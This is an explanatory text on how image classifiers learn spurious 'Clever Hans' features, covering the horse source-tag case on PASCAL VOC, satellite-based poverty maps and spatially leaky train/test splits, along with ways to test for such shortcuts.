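*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics of small local patterns across the whole image and within parts of it, then adds them up with learned weights.

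The Fisher vector classifier and the network were almost equally good at finding horses. The longer preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports an average precision of 80.5 out of 100 for the classifier and 81.6 for the network. Average precision measures how consistently a model ranks horse photographs above the others.

The network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, while for some photographs the other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner. There the researchers found a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and people had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

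The researchers then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The second test is stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, because a clumsy edit might make any classifier miss a horse but would be very unlikely to make it mistake a car for one.

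The test score did not reveal the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this as common, since developers usually also choose between models using data that contain the same spurious feature.

Researchers call such behaviour a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, although Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to a neural network when they retell the case for meteorologists. The preprint suggests two reasons why the classifier did so. It has separate weights for different parts of the image, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use, and it had only the small benchmark to learn from. The network had been trained on many more animals in ImageNet,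 including zebras and one type of horse.

### Sorting attribution maps into groups

The tag can explain the classification of only about a fifth of the horse photographs, so the classifier must have used something else for the rest. Because inspecting thousands of maps by hand would take too long, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each.

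The method makes a relevance map for each photograph of interest, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and measures how similar each map is to every other. Suppose maps A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The method puts these values into a matrix. Each diagonal entry is one map's total similarity to the others, and every other entry is the similarity between two maps, with a minus sign. The eigenvalues of this matrix, numbers that summarise its structure, are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Well-separated groups produce one small eigenvalue each, so the jump after the second value suggests two groups. If all pairs had a similarity of 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, which suggests a single group.

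For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs, the analysis found four groups:

| Highlighted area | Suitable for recognising horses? |
|---|---|
| Horse and rider | Yes |
| Source tag in upright photographs | No |
| Source tag in wide photographs | No |
| Wooden hurdles and other riding equipment | No, though often found near horses |

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model that relies on the tag will miss horses in photographs without one, while a model that relies on poles will report horses where there are only poles.

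The analysis also exposed a spurious feature in the convolutional network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 categories by hand.

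Grouping compares the maps position by position, so the same source tag ended up in two groups, one for each shape of photograph. A cue that appears in a different place every time might not form a group. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises a similar concern about other ways of measuring shortcuts, which can hide features that change position or occur in only some of the images. Grouping also reveals only the strategies that a network uses on the supplied images. Sorting GREMLIN's maps from spring and summer could not have revealed that it would mistake cold winter ground for cloud.

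### From photographs to night lights to household surveys

Economists measure poverty by asking households what they own or spend. These surveys are expensive, and each typically covers only a few hundred places, too few to train a large network from scratch. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) addressed this shortage by training a network in stages for five African countries.

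They started with a network trained on ImageNet, which already had filters for edges and corners, and trained it to predict how bright each place is at night from a daytime satellite image. Satellites measure night lights everywhere, so labels are plentiful. *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (Xie, Jean and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version of this step, which used more than 330,000 daytime images of places sorted into three levels of brightness. With the three levels balanced, the network chose the right one 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

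In the last stage, the network turned each daytime image into a list of numbers (4,096 in the early version). The researchers averaged these over the images around each surveyed place and used a simple regression on the averages to predict household spending or wealth. This stage did not change the network's filters, so the network must have learned any filter for roads or roofs from the photographs or the night lights.

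Night lights alone are a poor measure of poverty, since most very poor places are equally dark. But roofing material and distance to a town vary both among poor places and among richer places that have lights. Jean and colleagues argue that a network can therefore learn to recognise such features from night lights and remain useful in places without lights.

### How researchers named the filters

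Xie and colleagues picked out the 25 images that most strongly activated each filter in the fifth convolutional layer and looked for what they had in common. They then overlaid a map of the filter's activation on each image. Many filters seemed to respond to towns, roads, water, forest or farmland, although nobody had labelled roads or fields. The filter for roads was most active along the roads.

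The maps make the match more convincing, because a filter that only responded more strongly to images of places with roads could have been active elsewhere in the image. But the researchers judged the match by eye from the strongest examples, so the match has the same weakness as the storm types in the hail network. Applying the overlap score from *Network Dissection* to existing road maps would be a stronger test. The names also simplify what some filters do. The "farmland" filter responds to grid-like patterns in general, which are also common in human-made structures.

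The researchers do not report switching off any of these filters to test whether the poverty predictions depend on them. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that they do. That study used untrained convolutional filters with random weights, and a regression on their outputs explained between 47% and 70% of the variation in wealth in ten countries. The comparison is loose because the surveys and most of the countries differ from those of Jean and colleagues, but useful poverty predictions evidently do not require filters that have learned to recognise roads.

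### How well the predictions worked

The models of Jean and colleagues explained 37% to 55% of the variation in average household spending in four countries, and 55% to 75% of the variation in wealth in five. Xie and colleagues also compared several kinds of input for predicting whether most surveyed households in a place in Uganda were poor:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
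|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on roofs, rooms, distances and similar | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Network trained on night lights | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Network trained on ordinary photographs only | 0.686 | 0.690 |
| Night lights themselves | 0.526 | 0.719 |

The network did nearly as well as the survey answers. It also avoided the main mistake of the classifier that used night lights directly, which was to label almost every unlit place poor when only 51% were. Training on night lights therefore gave the network information that the lights don't contain.

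Jean and colleagues randomly reassigned the satellite images to the wrong places and retrained the final model, 1,000 times for each country. None of these models predicted nearly as well as the real one. This rules out luck but not a spurious feature. The horse classifier would have passed the same test, because shuffling the photographs would also have broken the link between the tags and the label "horse".

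The results were weaker for poor places. Below the international poverty line, the network beat night lights in 81% of trials, but explained only 4 percentage points more of the variation on average. The Center for Global Development's *Can We Measure Poverty from Outer Space?* (2016) reports that the share explained near the poverty line was only about 10%, and estimates that a government using such predictions would correctly classify places near the line as poor or not poor about 60% of the time. That may be adequate for some research, but it is a weak basis for deciding who receives aid.

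### Towns and countryside

Aiken and colleagues investigated whether such models do much more than separate towns from countryside. Towns are richer on average in all ten of the countries they studied, and a town is easy to recognise from above. They scored the predictions for each country as a whole and then for its urban and rural regions separately:

| Regions included | Rank correlation with measured wealth, range over ten countries |
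|---|---|
| All | 0.71–0.83 |
| Urban only | 0.51–0.74 |
| Rural only | 0.40–0.82 |

In every country, the correlation fell clearly for at least one of the two groups. However, ranking places is harder when they are all similar, so a fall does not prove that a model relies on the difference between town and countryside. Suppose three villages have wealth (1, 2, 3) and three towns have (7, 8, 9). A model that can only tell towns from villages predicts (2, 2, 2) for the villages and (8, 8, 8) for the towns. A second model predicts (2, 1, 3) and (7, 9, 8), so it captures some of the differences within each group. Both explain 93% of the overall variation. The second model's rank correlation is 0.89 across all six places but only 0.5 within each group, even though its errors do not depend on whether a place is a village or a town.

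The direction of the errors is better evidence. Aiken and colleagues compared the satellite predictions with the true wealth values plus random noise of about the same size as the model's errors. Random noise mixes up the ranking, so it tends to make poor rural regions look richer than they are. In the United States and the Philippines, the satellite model instead ranked rural regions as poorer than they are. A simulated aid programme based on its predictions gave rural regions a share of places that was 2 to 3 percentage points too large, and so missed some of the urban poor. Wealth is relatively weakly linked to urbanisation in these two countries, so a model that relied too heavily on signs of a town would be expected to make this error.

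In the other eight countries, the programme gave rural regions 1 to 5 points too few places. This seems to be mainly because the model's predictions are too close to the average, which makes the poorest regions look less poor. Setting separate thresholds for urban and rural regions corrected the allocation, but only when the researchers knew from other data which regions were urban. The correction failed when they used satellite predictions of urbanisation instead, which makes sense if those predictions contain much the same information as the wealth predictions.

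Unlike the source tag, urbanisation can be a useful feature. A map that separates towns from villages helps to find the poorest parts of a country if most poor people live in villages, but it is misleading when an agency uses it to choose between neighbourhoods in the same city.

Poverty maps can also mislead when researchers use them to measure change. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that predicts village wealth from daytime images and then uses the predictions to estimate the effects of policy. If a programme builds roads and the network's predictions of wealth depend on roads, predicted wealth may rise even if no household has become wealthier.

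### Neighbouring images in training and test sets

Images of neighbouring places usually look alike and have similar labels. If researchers split the images into training and test sets at random, many test images will have close neighbours in the training set. A network can then score well by recognising the place instead of the feature it should detect. For example, if a drone photographs an all-spruce forest in evening light and an all-beech forest at noon, the colour of the light predicts the species perfectly. Testing the network on a third forest would expose the problem, which a random split of the first two would miss.

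Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, measured the effect for a convolutional network that maps ten tree species in drone photographs. They had 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 by 100 m, and cut the photographs into non-overlapping tiles about 2.6 m wide. They trained the network on 80% of the tiles from 10, 25 or 40 sites, then tested it both on the remaining tiles from those sites and on tiles from seven sites not used in training.

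| Sites in the training data | How much the random test overstated the F1 score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.9% |
| 25 | 17.7% |
| 40 | 14.6% |

The researchers repeated the split five times with different sites, which makes it less likely that the unseen sites were harder for other reasons. They also found little or no relation between the overstatement and the date, time of day, tree density or species mix.

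The researchers measured how alike the tiles were by compressing each one with an autoencoder and comparing the codes. Similarity fell steeply as the distance between tiles increased to 20 m, partly because tiles that close together can show the same tree. Beyond that distance, tiles from the same site were still more alike than tiles from different sites, so a 20 m gap between training and test tiles would not have been enough. Randomly flipping the training images or changing their brightness, a common way to make networks more robust, did not reduce the problem either.

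Kattenborn and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which Ploton and colleagues (2020) estimated forest biomass from satellite data with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The model looked accurate when the data were split at random into training and test sets, but had virtually no skill when the test areas were separate from the training areas. It had learned where the satellite data came from and how much biomass there was nearby. *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context* explains that a flexible model can reproduce any spatial pattern in its training data if its inputs reveal the location, even if the pattern has nothing to do with those inputs. This can make the model worse, because it may fail to learn the real relationship.

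Researchers disagree about when a random split is acceptable, largely because they use the test score for different purposes. If a network will fill gaps in a map between surveyed places, each new place will also have surveyed neighbours, so a random split can be a fair test. Aiken and colleagues chose random splits partly for this reason. A network intended for a new region should be tested in a region it was not trained on. In an earlier review, Kattenborn and colleagues found that over 90% of studies using convolutional networks had not separated training and test data in space, though many drew conclusions about how well their methods would work elsewhere.

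### Places that differ from their neighbours

Few cases of spurious features in Earth-observation models seem to have been published in 2025 and 2026. The closest examples concern the influence of a place's surroundings.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13,985 small districts in Sri Lanka by poverty. The model used phone records, environmental data and the outputs of a convolutional network applied to satellite images. The 25% of districts it ranked poorest included 83% of those that were poorest according to the census. A random split gave a result 4.1 percentage points higher than a split that kept neighbouring districts together in larger administrative areas.

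This difference is much smaller than the one in the tree study, but the leakage may be larger than it suggests. Districts on either side of an administrative border can still resemble each other, and some share the same phone masts. Algama and colleagues also lack records of how the convolutional network was trained, so it may have learned from the labels of districts that later appeared in the test set.

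Prediction errors were 10.8% higher in districts whose wealth differed sharply from that of their neighbours, and the link was stronger for models that used only remote-sensing data. A model that relied partly on a district's surroundings would produce this pattern, but Algama and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed the cause. Coarse data could also produce it. If a phone mast or a climate measurement covers several districts, its values cannot distinguish a poor district from the rich ones around it, whatever the model has learned.

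*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) addresses the same risk for networks that identify damaged buildings. Neighbouring buildings usually suffer similar damage, so using the surroundings helps a network on average. But it might also lead the network to report an intact house among ruins as destroyed, or to overlook a single collapsed house on an undamaged street, an error that would particularly matter to a rescue team. The paper notes that researchers have often tested for this by changing the context of ordinary photographs, but have rarely done so in damage assessment.

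### Tests for a suspected spurious feature

Researchers can detect a spurious feature without knowing it in advance by testing the network on a whole region, season or sensor held out from training. Running GREMLIN in winter revealed its problem with cold ground, which nobody had been looking for. For drone or satellite images, Kattenborn and colleagues recommend holding out several complete flights or acquisitions, because images from the same flight or acquisition share light, season and camera settings.

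This test misses any spurious feature that is also present in the held-out data. Jean and colleagues found that models trained in one African country often worked nearly as well in another, though the Center for Global Development notes that a model trained in Malawi explained only 19% of the variation in spending in Nigeria. The models that did transfer had not merely memorised places, but if towns are richer than villages in both countries, a model that only recognised towns would transfer too. A model can also do poorly on the test even if it uses a genuine feature, because that feature can have a different meaning elsewhere. For example, thatched roofs might indicate poverty in one country and tourist hotels in another.

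Adding and removing the suspected cue gives the most direct evidence about a particular model, as in the source tag experiment. This requires knowing what to edit, and the edit itself can change the model's output for other reasons. A good control for the source tag would be to remove an equally large patch of background from another corner, and to add a line of text that never appears on horse photographs. If only the original tag changed the classification from car to horse, the classifier would be responding to that tag and not to text in general.

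An edit can also have little effect because other cues remain, as with the smoothed storm clouds. Some cues are almost impossible to edit. Turning a town into a village would change its roads, roofs, fields and vegetation at once, so the result would show little about any one of them.

The remaining option is to find real examples in which the cue and the label disagree and score them separately. The table gives an invented case of a model that calls every village poor and every town rich:

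| Group | Number of places | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Poor villages | 450 | 100% |
| Rich towns | 450 | 100% |
| Rich villages | 50 | 0% |
| Poor towns | 50 | 0% |

The overall accuracy is 90%, but accuracy in the worst group is zero. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* describes methods that judge a model by its accuracy in the worst group and then raise that accuracy, either by giving the group more weight in training or by retraining only the last layer.

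Such groups are often small. If a model is right about 12 of 20 poor towns, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. The examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue. To protect people's privacy, the survey organisations shift the published locations by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, according to Aiken and colleagues. A poor neighbourhood may therefore be paired with images of the rich one beside it, and even a perfect model would then get it wrong.

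None of these tests can detect a systematic error in the label itself. The wealth measure that Algama and colleagues used is based mostly on housing and possessions, and it identified only 17 of the 25 areas that were poorest by household consumption. A model that reproduced this measure perfectly would still miss about a third of those areas.

### Unfamiliar features that may be real

Rejecting every feature that experts do not recognise would avoid some spurious ones, but it would also discard any discoveries. According to the preprint by Lapuschkin and colleagues, people who know what a decision should depend on can use that knowledge to judge the model. If they do not know but have good reason to trust the model, its explanation may teach them something. In the preprint's example, a classifier finds splice sites, the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic material. Explaining its decisions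 revealed which short sequences mattered most, and biologists could then study those sequences.

The condition about trust matters because high test accuracy alone is not a good reason to trust a model. The horse classifier was accurate, but a researcher who knew nothing about horses might have concluded from its maps that horses are usually found near small printed text.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for. One filter that Xie and colleagues examined responds to water, barren land and forest alike. Geographers would not group these together, but the network's task was to predict night lights, and all three are usually dark. The filter might still make poverty harder to predict, since people who live beside a forest and people who live beside a desert may have very different incomes.

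A familiar feature can also be unreliable. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, which most people would consider sensible. When the researchers showed it a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as "aeroplane". Someone who looked only for strange features would have noticed the source tag but might easily have accepted the water as a valid clue.

A better approach is to treat an unfamiliar feature as a hypothesis and test it the same way as a familiar one. For example, IntenseStormNet seems to use a sharp cloud edge, which has a plausible physical cause but has not yet passed these tests.

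How much evidence a feature needs depends on how it will be used. A scientist loses little by investigating a feature that turns out to be spurious, but a forecaster or aid agency may cause harm by relying on one. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model restricted to expert-approved strategies may be less accurate on average, in return for fewer catastrophic errors. Some of that accuracy may be lost by excluding real patterns that nobody has yet recognised, so it would be worth keeping the unrestricted model too and studying the cases that only it gets right.
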